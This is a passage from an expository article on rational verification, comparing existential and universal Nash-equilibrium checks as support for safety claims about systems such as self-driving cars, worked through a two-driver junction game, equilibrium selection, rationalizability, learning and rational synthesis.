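# Safe in some equilibrium or in every equilibrium: which check supports a safety claim about strategic human users

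## Games, equilibria and the two checks

Rational verification is a branch of formal verification, the field of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish whether a system behaves as its designers intend. It deals with systems that contain several decision-makers, each with its own interests. A verifier models them as players in a game, works out how they would act if each pursued its interests, and checks whether a stated property would then hold. For an AI system, the players may be people, such as the drivers who share a road with a self-driving car. Such a game often has several equilibria, outcomes in which no player would benefit from changing only its own behavior, and the property may hold in one equilibrium and fail in another. The verifier can therefore check whether the property holds in some equilibrium or in every equilibrium. Which check can support a claim that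 the system is safe depends on how people settle on an equilibrium, if they settle on one at all.

### Model checking and the people in the model

Model checking is the most successful automatic method of formal verification. An engineer abstracts the system into a finite set of states and the steps between them. A run is a path through these states that represents one complete history of the system. The engineer then writes a specification φ, a formal statement of a property that the system's behaviour must have. Engineers usually write φ in a temporal logic, a language for describing how events unfold over time. A common choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which extends ordinary logic with operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). For example, G ¬crash means that the system never enters a crash state. A model checker is a program that determines whether the runs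 satisfy φ, and most practical ones output a violating run if one exists.

This method needs a model of both the system and its surroundings. The model of the surroundings usually covers everything they could do. Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines (2022), in *Pareto-Rational Verification*, point out that a faithful and precise model may be difficult or even impossible to provide when software interacts with human users, as when self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. An engineer can work out a braking controller's possible behaviours from its code, but has no equivalent description of a human driver.

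The same difficulty appears in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a prominent proposal for AI safety that describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a formal proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this work under guaranteed safety by design and lists world models with formal guarantees as one part of it.

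Because the proof holds only relative to the world model, it doesn't cover anything people do that the model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask that the world model cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, include too much rather than too little. They also give an example of why past behaviour is a poor substitute. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver's intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles. But that estimate may no longer hold if human drivers grow used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. The car's safety record therefore depends on what other drivers have learned about it.

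The framework models people using nondeterminism. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, and they suggest giving up high accuracy. The world model then lists a set of possible behaviours for each person without ranking them by likelihood. The verifier must establish that the specification holds for every behaviour profile, meaning every combination of one behaviour per person. Nondeterminism is a term from automata theory and does not mean randomness, although a single behaviour in the set may itself involve chance.

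How useful such a guarantee is, and whether anyone can obtain it, depends on the size of the set. A small game shows this.

### Two drivers at a junction

Two drivers reach a junction at the same moment. Each chooses to Go or to Wait without seeing what the other has chosen. If both go, they collide and each loses 10. If one goes and the other waits, the first to cross gains 2 and the other, who crosses afterwards, gains 1. If both wait, neither crosses and neither gains anything. In the table, driver 1's payoff comes first in each pair.

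| | Driver 2: Go | Driver 2: Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: Go** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| **Driver 1: Wait** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the specification is "no collision" and each driver can choose Go or Wait, the verifier must check four combinations. The specification fails in one of them, (Go, Go), so the check fails even though neither driver wants that outcome.

Now suppose that driver 1 is a self-driving car whose program the engineers can choose. Only a program that always waits rules out a collision whatever the other driver does. But the car may then never cross, because the other driver may wait as well. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) describes the extreme case: if every other driver on the road might conspire against the passenger, the car has to stay in the garage. A check against all conceivable behaviour gives the strongest guarantee, but few useful systems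 would pass it.

In equilibrium checking, the verifier states what people want and considers only the behaviour that fits those wants, rather than everything they could do. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) requires the system to enforce φ only in those executions in which the agents around it behave rationally with regard to their own objectives. The engineer therefore has to supply people's objectives instead of a description of their behaviour. This is often easier, as when a driver wants to cross without an accident but it is hard to write down how the driver will behave.

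Modelling preferences can also reveal behaviour that is hard to notice in a list of everything that could happen. *Rational Verification* (Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of eBay, where auctions have a fixed deadline and bidders respond by waiting until the last possible moment to bid, a practice known as sniping. A nondeterministic model of the auction includes runs with late bids but does not distinguish them from the many other possible runs. Adding bidders' preferences to the model shows that late bidding is to be expected.

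The narrower check is easier to pass but depends on more assumptions. A proof that assumes rational behaviour does not cover a driver who misjudges the payoffs, or one whose payoffs the engineer got wrong.

### Strategies, profiles and Nash equilibrium

A few definitions from game theory make "the behaviour that fits those wants" exact. A player is anyone who makes choices in the game. A strategy is a rule for choosing a player's next action based on the history so far. At the junction, each driver acts once, so a strategy amounts to Go or Wait. A strategy profile σ = (σ₁, …, σₙ) contains one strategy for each of the n players. A pure strategy involves no randomness, so a profile of pure strategies produces exactly one run in a deterministic system. This run is written ρ(σ), and ρ(σ) ⊨ φ means that it satisfies the specification φ. A mixed strategy chooses among pure strategies at random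 with fixed probabilities, so a profile with mixed strategies produces a probability distribution over runs.

Players also need preferences over runs. In the model of Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, each player has a goal written in LTL and prefers any run that achieves it to any run that does not. Numerical payoffs, such as those at the junction, allow finer distinctions. Write uᵢ(σ) for the payoff of player i under the profile σ, or for the expected payoff if σ involves chance, and σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except i. The profile σ is a Nash equilibrium if

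uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σᵢ′) for every player i and every alternative strategy σᵢ′.

In equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone. The definition does not consider two players who change together, and it rules out even gains too small to matter. A looser notion, the epsilon-equilibrium, allows such small gains.

Nash equilibrium is one of several accounts of rational behaviour. Bruyère and colleagues instead treat the system's environment as a single agent with several objectives. In their example, a self-driving car meets two other cars and a set of traffic lights at a junction, and the environment's objectives include turning each light green and letting cars cross without accidents. Their check covers only Pareto-optimal behaviour, where no alternative would achieve all the same objectives and at least one more. This suits an environment under common management better than it suits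 two strangers with competing interests, for whom Nash equilibrium is the usual starting point.

### The equilibria of the junction game

Two of the four pure profiles are equilibria. At (Go, Wait), driver 1 would drop from 2 to 0 by waiting, and driver 2 would drop from 1 to −10 by going. The same reasoning applies to (Wait, Go) with the drivers swapped. The other two profiles are not equilibria. At (Go, Go), either driver could move from −10 to 1 by waiting, and at (Wait, Wait), either could move from 0 to 2 by going.

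A third equilibrium uses mixed strategies. Suppose that driver 2 goes with probability q. Driver 1's expected payoffs are then

Go: −10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 12q

Wait: 1·q + 0·(1 − q) = q.

If one of these is larger, driver 1 does best to choose that action every time. Driver 1 is willing to randomise only if they are equal, so 2 − 12q = q, which gives q = 2/13, or about 15%. The game is symmetric, so driver 1 must also go with probability 2/13 to keep driver 2 indifferent. There are no other equilibria, because a driver who faces a pure strategy has a single best reply, which is also pure.

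In the mixed equilibrium both drivers go with probability (2/13)² = 4/169, so they collide about 2.4% of the time. Both wait with probability (11/13)² = 121/169, or about 72%. In the remaining 26% one driver crosses first, and each driver is equally likely to be the one who does. Each driver's expected payoff is 2/13, whereas even the driver who crosses second in a pure equilibrium receives 1. Neither driver can raise their expected payoff by changing strategy alone.

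A heavier penalty for collisions makes them rarer in this equilibrium, but no finite penalty eliminates them. If the penalty is c, the same calculation gives q = 2/(c + 3). Raising c from 10 to 100 lowers the probability of a collision from 2.4% to about 0.04%.

### The existential and the universal check

Write NE(G) for the set of Nash equilibria of a game G. Wooldridge and colleagues pose two questions about a specification φ, known as E-Nash and A-Nash:

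Existential check (E-Nash): ∃σ ∈ NE(G) such that ρ(σ) ⊨ φ

Universal check (A-Nash): ∀σ ∈ NE(G), ρ(σ) ⊨ φ

The existential check tests whether φ holds in at least one equilibrium, and the universal check tests whether it holds in all of them. The two can easily give different results. For example, the specification "driver 1 crosses first" is written in LTL as ¬cross₂ U (cross₁ ∧ ¬cross₂), meaning that driver 2 does not cross until a moment when driver 1 is crossing and driver 2 is not. It holds at (Go, Wait), so it passes the existential check. It fails at (Wait, Go), which is also an equilibrium, so it fails the universal check. An analyst who ran only the existential check could truthfully report that the property is consistent with rational behaviour by both drivers, but its negation is also consistent with rational behaviour, because it holds at (Wait, Go).

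"No collision" holds in both pure equilibria, so it passes both checks if the verifier admits only pure strategies. The mixed equilibrium can produce several runs, one of which is a collision, so a verifier who admits it must first decide what it means for φ to hold there. If φ must hold with certainty, "no collision" fails the universal check. If the specification instead limits the probability of a collision, as the guaranteed-safe framework allows, it passes with a limit of 5% but fails with a limit of 1%. The table compares these results with the worst-case check over every profile.

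| Specification | Every profile | Every pure equilibrium | Every equilibrium, mixed included | Some equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | fails | holds | fails | holds |
| Collision probability at most 5% | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Driver 1 crosses first | fails | fails | fails | holds |

Every equilibrium is a profile, so a property that holds in all profiles also holds in all equilibria. If the game has at least one equilibrium, a property that holds in all equilibria holds in at least one. Neither converse is true in general.

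The existential check suits cases where one designer controls all the players. Gutierrez and colleagues describe two robots in a warehouse, modelled as a 4 × 4 grid with obstacles. Each robot starts in a corner, must move at every step and aims to reach the opposite corner. The designer wants equilibrium strategies that take both robots to their goals without a collision. In one layout, no such equilibrium exists because only one robot has a safe pair of squares to shuttle between while the other passes. In a second layout, both robots have such a pair, and a safe equilibrium exists. A single equilibrium is enough here because the designer can install its strategies in both robots, which no designer can do with human drivers.

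Papers sometimes use the term "rational verification" for both checks. Wooldridge and colleagues apply it to "some or all" equilibria. Brice uses it only for the universal question and notes that other work sometimes uses it for the existential one. A claim that a system has passed rational verification could therefore refer to either check, so readers need to find out whether it covers some equilibrium or every equilibrium.

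### How one check answers the other

With pure strategies, each profile yields one run, and that run satisfies either φ or its negation ¬φ. It follows that φ holds in every equilibrium exactly when ¬φ holds in none:

∀σ ∈ NE(G), ρ(σ) ⊨ φ ⟺ there is no σ ∈ NE(G) with ρ(σ) ⊨ ¬φ.

An algorithm for the existential check can therefore also perform the universal one. Gutierrez and colleagues run the existential check on ¬φ and reverse the answer. If the search succeeds, it returns a counterexample, which is an equilibrium in which the specification fails. For "driver 1 crosses first", the search would return (Wait, Go). If the search finds nothing, the universal claim is true, though possibly only because the game has no equilibrium.

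This duality gives the existential check a second role in safety work. Besides testing whether some equilibrium satisfies φ, it can be run on ¬φ to test whether rational players could sustain a failure, in which case a positive result counts against safety. With mixed strategies, the negation of "φ holds with certainty" is "φ fails with some positive probability", so the search must cover any equilibrium in which a collision is possible. At the junction it would find the mixed equilibrium, which has a 4 in 169 chance of a collision.

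### When the system's strategy is fixed

So far every player has been free to change strategy. An AI system that runs a given program cannot do so, and its engineers want to know how people will respond to that program. Brice therefore uses a system-fixed equilibrium, in which the strategy of one player, Leader, is fixed and no other player gains by changing strategy alone. His version of the universal check tests whether Leader's payoff exceeds a chosen threshold in every such equilibrium. The check also applies to a description that permits several programs, as an unfinished design might, in which case the payoff must exceed the threshold for all of them.

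If driver 1 at the junction is a self-driving car that always waits, driver 2 receives 2 by going and 0 by waiting. The only system-fixed equilibrium is therefore (Wait, Go), in which nobody collides and both cars get across. The worst-case check could not establish that both cars get across. A car that always goes also passes the system-fixed equilibrium check, because the other driver's best reply is to wait, but avoiding a collision then depends entirely on the other driver knowing what the car will do and acting on it.

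With only one person left to respond, the game no longer has several equilibria. It has several again when the system deals with two people who also deal with each other. For example, if the self-driving car is in the queue behind two human drivers, its program is fixed, so the drivers play exactly the game in the first table, with all three of its equilibria.

*Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes the same problem in a traffic game between two cars moving in opposite directions. The game has two Nash equilibria, so it is unclear which action each driver should take, even though both know the rules the other uses to rank outcomes. The paper proposes that drivers communicate their intended actions or that all self-driving cars follow a common convention. Without either, driver 1 may expect (Go, Wait) while driver 2 expects (Wait, Go). Both then go and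 collide, although each is following an equilibrium strategy.

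## What each answer guarantees when nobody chooses the equilibrium

A safety claim concerns what will happen when particular people meet a particular system. Neither check can establish such a claim alone, because the result also depends on how the people play the game. Written out in full, the argument from the existential check is:

1. φ holds in the equilibrium σ*.
2. The people will play σ*.
3. Therefore φ will hold.

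Checking for safety in some equilibrium establishes only that a safe equilibrium exists. *The complexity of rational synthesis for concurrent games* (Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard, 2017) points out that the guarantee holds only while the agents keep to the chosen equilibrium. Otherwise "anything can happen", and the agents may play another equilibrium that violates the specification.

The argument from the universal check is:

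1. φ holds in every equilibrium.
2. The people will play an equilibrium.
3. Therefore φ will hold.

Line 2 is now a weaker assumption, since any equilibrium satisfies it. But it is still an assumption about people, and the check does not establish it.

### What could lead people to the good equilibrium

Suppose driver 1 is taking a patient to hospital and the specification is "driver 1 crosses first". An engineer who knows only that some equilibrium satisfies the specification must explain why the drivers will end up at (Go, Wait) rather than (Wait, Go).

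A public instruction is the most direct explanation of why players would reach a particular equilibrium. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, calls an outcome self-enforcing if no player has an incentive to deviate when someone recommends it to all of them. A sign that tells driver 2 to give way recommends such an outcome, the equilibrium (Go, Wait), so nobody has to enforce the sign. A sign that told both drivers to wait would fail, because each would gain by going if the other obeyed. The first sign still works only if both drivers see it and each expects the other to follow it. An existential result supports a safety claim when an authority can issue a single instruction and confirm that it reaches everyone, provided the equilibrium does not depend on a threat that no rational player would carry out.

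Drivers who can signal to each other may agree on an equilibrium without a sign. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, gives the best case for relying on this. Suppose the players reach a non-binding agreement before they play. At least one of them will want to break it unless it is an equilibrium. If it is, each player expects the others to keep to it and so does best to keep to it too. A player who expects the other to break it could still rationally break it, but Bernheim considers this improbable. Reaching an agreement is harder, because the negotiation is itself a game. At the junction each driver would rather go first, and a flash of the headlights can mean either "after you" or "I'm coming through".

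People who cannot communicate may still coordinate if one option stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Bernheim discusses Schelling's example of two people who must meet in New York City without an agreed place. Two natives will generally go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists to the Empire State Building. But if a native has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habit, no single place stands out. A focal point therefore helps only if everyone recognises it and expects the others to recognise it. An engineer who relies on one needs evidence about the people who will use the system, and that evidence may not apply to users from elsewhere.

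A convention is a focal point established by past behavior. If drivers in a town have always given way to the car on the right, a driver who expects this to continue does best to do the same. Such a convention is probably the strongest support for an existential claim about traffic, because an engineer can observe it before making the claim. But it works only if both drivers know it and think it applies to their encounter. A human driver who meets an empty car with no steering wheel may not be sure that the usual rule applies.

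### Selecting an equilibrium from the payoffs

The supports described so far come from outside the game, but game theorists have also tried to select one equilibrium from the payoffs alone. Van Damme traces the motive to an argument by John Nash, who introduced the equilibrium concept in 1950. Nash reasoned that a rational prediction should be unique, players should be able to use it, and knowing it should not lead anyone to act against it. Any prediction that meets these conditions is an equilibrium. But a game with several equilibria seems to have no unique prediction, so the argument works only if some theory selects one of them.

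John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a general theory of this kind in 1988. Discussion of it centers on two criteria, payoff dominance and risk dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player receives more in it. Risk dominance instead depends on how much players would lose by deviating. In a game with two players and two actions each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the pure equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone.

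An example in *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) illustrates the best case for risk dominance. The two players prefer different equilibria, as the drivers do. Equilibrium A gives them payoffs of 1 and 2, and equilibrium B gives them 2 and 1. Deviating alone from A would lower the players' payoffs by 5 and 6, a product of 30, while deviating alone from B would lower them by 3 and 2, a product of 6. The larger product makes A risk-dominant. Nash remarked that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" A, but did not describe the evidence.

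At the junction, neither criterion selects a pure equilibrium. Each driver does better in a different one, so neither equilibrium is payoff dominant. At (Go, Wait), driver 1 would lose 2 by deviating and driver 2 would lose 11, giving a product of 22. At (Wait, Go), the losses swap and the product is the same, so neither equilibrium is risk dominant. Because the game is symmetric, payoffs alone give no reason to favour either driver. A selection theory based only on payoffs would therefore lead to the mixed equilibrium, which is the only one that treats the drivers alike, but also the only one in which they can crash. There, driver 1 crosses first only 13% of the time, and the drivers collide 2.4% of the time.

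Unequal payoffs can break the tie. If the patient's condition raises driver 1's payoff for crossing first from 2 to 4, the product at (Go, Wait) rises to 44 and the product at (Wait, Go) stays at 22. But driver 2 can apply the criterion only if they know about the patient, and ambulances have sirens partly to give other drivers that information.

Even when people can see the payoffs, they may not follow the criteria. The abstract of *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports a coordination game in which only half of the subjects chose the strategy belonging to the equilibrium that was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Bernheim's more basic objection is that a technique that always isolated one equilibrium would still be a psychological hypothesis. It would predict behaviour only if it captured something people already found salient.

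Brandl and Brandt (2023) show in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* that any theory that discards some Nash equilibria must violate at least one of three axioms. The axioms apply to rules that assign a non-empty set of strategy profiles to every finite game. First, duplicating an action must make no real difference to play. Second, if players would play a profile in each of two games, they must also play it when a coin toss decides between the games after they have chosen. Third, players must give some probability to an action that is better than all their others whatever the opponents do. The only rule that satisfies all three axioms returns every Nash equilibrium of every game. A defender of selection can reject an axiom, and the coin-toss condition is open to dispute, but a verifier can't present the selected equilibrium as a consequence of rationality.

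### Following different equilibria

The universal check tests a claim in every equilibrium, so its result doesn't depend on which one is selected. "No collision" passes when drivers use only pure strategies, so the claim seems safe whichever equilibrium they prefer.

But if each driver follows the equilibrium that favours them, both go and collide. The universal check misses this miscoordination because (Go, Go) is not an equilibrium. The drivers also miscoordinate if each follows the equilibrium that favours the other, in which case neither crosses.

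Nash's 1951 paper contains the condition under which this cannot happen. A game satisfies the interchangeability condition if, whenever σ and τ are equilibria, replacing any player's strategy in σ with that player's strategy in τ produces another equilibrium:

σ, τ ∈ NE(G) ⟹ (σ₋ᵢ, τᵢ) ∈ NE(G) for every player i.

Nash called a game solvable if it meets this condition. Even if each player in a solvable game follows a different equilibrium, the strategies they play together form an equilibrium. This is because we can start from player 1's equilibrium and swap in the other players' strategies one at a time, and every swap produces another equilibrium. In a solvable game, the universal check therefore covers players who have different equilibria in mind.

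Every two-person zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, is solvable. That result doesn't apply to traffic, where both drivers lose in a crash. Players can also miscoordinate when their interests don't conflict. In another of Nash's examples, two players each receive 1 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road and must each pull to one side are in much the same position. They want exactly the same thing, yet the game is not solvable. Because the two pure equilibria are symmetric, neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance favors either one.

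Miscoordination can also make claims about probability false. The claim "collision probability is at most 5%" passes the universal check with mixed strategies included. But if driver 1 follows (Go, Wait) while driver 2 follows the mixed equilibrium, driver 1 always goes and driver 2 goes with probability 2/13, so they collide about 15% of the time.

A verifier can guard against this by checking more profiles. Bernheim distinguishes the set of equilibria from the set of all combinations of equilibrium strategies, in which each player's strategy belongs to some equilibrium but not necessarily the same one. If the verifier checks φ on every such combination, it no longer has to assume that people agree on an equilibrium, only that each of them plays a strategy from one.

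### What players must know about one another

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) begins with a simple condition that would justify assuming people play an equilibrium. If each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others have chosen, then the choices form a Nash equilibrium, since each is a best reply to the others. The drivers at the junction don't meet this condition, because each chooses without seeing what the other has chosen.

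The paper's main theorems assume that players know each other's conjectures rather than each other's choices. A player's conjecture is the probability they give to each thing the others might do. If two players both know all the payoffs, and each knows the other's conjecture and knows that the other is rational, then their pair of conjectures is a Nash equilibrium. Any action that player 2 thinks player 1 might choose must be a best reply to player 1's conjecture, because player 2 knows that conjecture and knows that player 1 is rational. The same holds with the players swapped, so each conjecture gives positive probability only to best replies to the other, which is what a mixed equilibrium requires.

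This result is weaker than a safety claim needs, because it concerns what drivers expect rather than what they do. Suppose each driver believes the other will go with probability 2/13, and each knows the other believes this. Their conjectures form the mixed equilibrium, and the theorem's conditions all hold. Going and waiting have the same expected payoff for both drivers, so both can rationally go, and they collide. The conditions don't imply the 2.4% collision rate either, since 2/13 measures only what the drivers believe about each other. To establish that rate, the verifier must also show that drivers go 2/13 of the time and that their choices are independent.

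For three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger also require a common prior, which means that the players' probabilities differ only because they have different information. The conjectures must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

An example in the paper shows how equilibrium can fail when players know each other's conjectures but lack this endless chain. Two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. A third player can take a safe payoff of 2 or bet on a match, which pays 3 if the choices match and nothing otherwise. In the only equilibrium, the first two players choose heads or tails with equal probability, so the bet is worth 1.5 and the third player takes the safe payoff. Now suppose the third player still thinks each of the others is equally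 likely to choose heads or tails, but thinks their choices will match with probability 3/4. The bet is then worth 2.25, so the third player bets. All three are rational, know one another's conjectures and share a common prior, but their conjectures do not form an equilibrium.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and players can also reach an equilibrium by accident. Brandl and Brandt note that later researchers proved versions of the theorems with somewhat weaker common-knowledge assumptions. Aumann and Brandenburger give one plausible case in which a person knows another's conjecture. A car buyer may know what statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain, and therefore what he expects of her. Published data on driving could play a similar role at a junction if drivers based their expectations on it. But two strangers who arrive at a junction together will usually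 have only a rough idea of what the other expects. A verifier who assumes equilibrium play therefore needs evidence for it other than the drivers' rationality.

### Rationalizable strategies

Bernheim and, independently, Pearce (1984, *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*) worked out what follows from rationality without assuming equilibrium. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the other players' strategies, and that belief includes only strategies those players could justify in the same way. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* describes rationalizability as the consequence of common knowledge of the game's structure and the players' rationality alone.

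For a finite game, van Damme gives a procedure for finding the rationalizable actions. Start with the set C₀ of all the players' actions. At each round, keep only the actions that are a best reply to some belief about opponents who use the actions still remaining:

Cₜ₊₁ = B(Cₜ), where B(C) contains the best replies to beliefs confined to C.

The actions that survive every round are called rationalizable. With two players, they are the actions left after repeatedly deleting strictly dominated ones, those that some other strategy beats whatever the opponent does. With more players, which actions are rationalizable can depend on whether a player may believe that the opponents' choices are correlated. Bernheim rules out such beliefs, while *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2022) allows them.

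At the junction, the procedure deletes nothing, because Go is the best reply to Wait and Wait is the best reply to Go. All four profiles are therefore rationalizable, including the one in which both drivers go and collide. Driver 1 may go because they expect driver 2 to wait, and they may expect this because they think driver 2 expects them to go. If driver 2 reasons the same way, both drivers are wrong about each other, though neither has made a logical error.

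However, going is a best reply only if the other driver goes with probability at most 2/13, so a rational driver who goes must be at least 85% sure that the other will wait. If a collision costs 100 instead of 10, the figure rises to 98%. The rationalizability check gives the same result in both cases, that a collision is possible, even though far fewer drivers may be 98% sure than 85% sure.

The check can still exclude much behaviour that a worst-case check would have to include. Suppose each driver has two more actions. Block means stopping in the middle of the junction, which gives the driver a payoff of -3 whatever the other does. Detour means taking another road, which always gives -1. If the other driver blocks the junction, going gives -10 and waiting gives -2. If the other driver takes the detour, going gives 2 and waiting gives 0. Block is always worse than Detour, so the procedure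 deletes Block first. A driver would have reason to choose Detour only if the other might block the junction. With Block gone, waiting never gives less than 0, so the procedure deletes Detour too. "Nobody blocks the junction" therefore holds in every rationalizable profile, although it fails if drivers may do anything they are able to do.

### The claims in order of strength

These sets of profiles are nested, so a property that holds throughout a larger set also holds throughout the smaller ones. Every equilibrium is a combination of equilibrium strategies. Every equilibrium strategy is rationalizable, because a player can justify it by expecting the others to play their parts in the same equilibrium. Every rationalizable profile is one that people could play. The table applies this to the junction game with four actions and pure strategies.

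| Where φ must hold | What the claim assumes about people | No collision | Nobody blocks | Driver 1 crosses first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every behaviour | They do something that the model includes | fails | fails | fails |
| Every rationalizable profile | They are rational, and the game and their rationality are common knowledge | fails | holds | fails |
| Every combination of equilibrium strategies | Each follows their part of some equilibrium | fails | holds | fails |
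| Every equilibrium | All follow the same equilibrium | holds | holds | fails |
| Some equilibrium | All follow a particular equilibrium in which φ holds | holds | holds | holds |

The claim in the top row is the strongest because it assumes the least about people. Safety in every equilibrium implies safety in some equilibrium only if the game has an equilibrium, since otherwise the claim about every equilibrium is vacuously true.

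At the junction, the rationalizable profiles and the combinations of equilibrium strategies happen to be the same. Bernheim gives a game in which they differ. Each of the two players has four strategies, and in the only equilibrium both choose their second. Their first and third strategies are also rationalizable, because they form a cycle of best replies. Player A's first is a best reply to B's third, which is a best reply to A's third, which is a best reply to B's first, which is a best reply to A's first. The players might even prefer this cycle to the equilibrium, since each expects 3.5 if they are equally likely to outguess each other, compared with 3 in equilibrium. A universal check of this game would examine only the equilibrium profile and miss this behaviour, even though there is only one equilibrium to select.

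The universal check supports a safety claim much better if only one profile is rationalizable. Equilibrium play then follows from common knowledge of the game and of the players' rationality, so the check needs no separate argument that people will coordinate. For example, when the self-driving car always waits and faces one human driver who knows its program, (Wait, Go) is the only rationalizable outcome, and the driver doesn't have to guess what the car will do.

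When strategies are continuous quantities, such as speeds, the result depends on how strongly players respond to one another. For two players, Bernheim shows that the only rationalizable strategies are the equilibrium ones if the best replies form a contraction, meaning that a change in strategies always produces a smaller change in the best replies. This condition is strict, and in the class of games Bernheim studies, any game with more than one equilibrium has infinitely many rationalizable strategies. A claim about all of them is then hard to establish, so a verifier may have to redesign the system or look for evidence about how people coordinate.

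### Learning through repeated play

A defender of equilibrium checking can reply that people rarely face a situation only once. Drivers meet at junctions every day, notice what works and adjust. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) discusses two interpretations of equilibrium from Nash's doctoral thesis, one as a rational prediction and one that he called "mass action". On the mass-action interpretation, as van Damme describes it, equilibrium can result when players repeat a game and learn from it, without looking far ahead or knowing one another's conjectures. Traffic suits this interpretation because the population is large, the situations are similar and mistakes are easy to notice. If learning does lead to an equilibrium, the universal check covers the resulting behaviour, but the existential check doesn't, because people may learn an unsafe one.

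Whether learning leads to equilibrium depends on how people learn. Suppose two drivers meet repeatedly and each plays the best reply to what the other did last time. If they begin at (Go, Go), both wait at the next meeting. Having seen the other wait, both then go. They collide at every second meeting and never reach an equilibrium. If only one driver adjusts at a time, they reach an equilibrium after one step. Bernheim proves that simultaneous adjustment eventually leads players to rationalizable strategies, but at the junction both going and waiting are rationalizable, so the result doesn't rule out any outcome.

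Bernheim also objects to the idea that fully rational players reach equilibrium through repetition. If they know they will meet again, they are playing a larger game in which today's choice may influence tomorrow's. A driver may go first today, at some risk, to build a reputation for never giving way. An equilibrium of the larger game need not consist of equilibria of the single encounter. If the players don't know the game will repeat, they have no reason to connect one encounter with the next.

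Research on learning algorithms shows more exactly what repetition can guarantee. A player has no regret if, over many rounds, they could not have done noticeably better on average by choosing the same action every time. Wang and colleagues explain that when all players learn without regret, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium and allows the players' choices to be correlated. Such an equilibrium can consist entirely of dominated actions, which no rational player would choose.

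The junction game shows how much this weakens a safety claim. Suppose that over many encounters the drivers collide one time in 12 and otherwise take equal turns going first. Each driver then averages 13/24 per encounter. Always waiting would have earned the same, and always going much less, so neither driver has any regret. The collision rate is about 8.3%, compared with 2.4% in the worst Nash equilibrium. The claim that the collision probability is at most 5% therefore passes the universal check, but the no-regret condition does not guarantee it. Some learning rules may do better, but a verifier who relies on learning would have to show that people follow one of them.

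Even successful learning takes time, and people can come to harm before a convention forms. In temporal logic, convergence to an equilibrium without crashes supports F G ¬crash, meaning that from some point on there are no crashes. A safety claim more often requires G ¬crash, which a single early crash violates. The difference matters far more at a road junction than when two people bump shopping trolleys while working out who goes first.

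A new AI system can also make experienced people beginners again. Drivers formed their conventions with other human drivers, and those conventions may not extend to a car that reacts differently. A software update can change the car's behaviour after people have grown used to it. Some encounters happen only once, as when a visitor drives through an unfamiliar city. For such first encounters, the engineer needs either a property that holds in every rationalizable profile or evidence that the people already share a rule for who goes first. If there is reason to doubt that they will act rationally, the property must hold for everything they might do.

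## Theorems on designing a system for one equilibrium or for all

Engineers who are still designing a system can look for a program to which people will respond safely, and algorithms can do part of the searching. Synthesis is the automatic construction of a system from its specification φ. Classical synthesis requires the system to satisfy φ whatever happens around it, so the algorithm treats everyone else as an opponent who wants the system to fail. In the junction example, only the car that always waits meets this requirement. Rational synthesis relaxes the requirement by assuming that the people or programs around the system pursue their own goals. It has an existential version and a universal version, and some problems can be solved in one but not in the other.

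### Suggesting an equilibrium to everyone

*Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) introduced the existential version of the problem. The designer supplies φ and an LTL goal for each agent in the system's environment. The algorithm returns a program for the system and a suggested strategy for each agent. Together, the program and strategies must form a system-fixed equilibrium in which φ holds.

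Their example is a file-sharing network with two members. Each wants to download again and again forever, can download only while the other uploads, and gains nothing by uploading. Suppose the designer writes the program for one member. No program can guarantee downloads, because a hostile partner could refuse to upload. But the program can play tit for tat, uploading at the first step and then copying the partner's previous move. The partner must then keep uploading to keep downloading, so a rational partner uploads. Because only one agent is left to respond, this holds in every system-fixed equilibrium, which is more than the definition requires.

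When several agents respond to the system and to each other, the definition requires only one good equilibrium and assumes that the agents follow the suggestion. Fisman and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of a technical standard published by a recognised authority, such as the engineering association IEEE. A programmer who implements the standard expects other programs to implement it too, so if the standard is an equilibrium, the programmer has no incentive to deviate from it. This is the most favourable setting for the public instruction described in the previous section, because programmers look for the standard before they start work, whereas drivers who meet at a junction have often read no common instructions except the road signs.

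### Requiring every equilibrium to be safe

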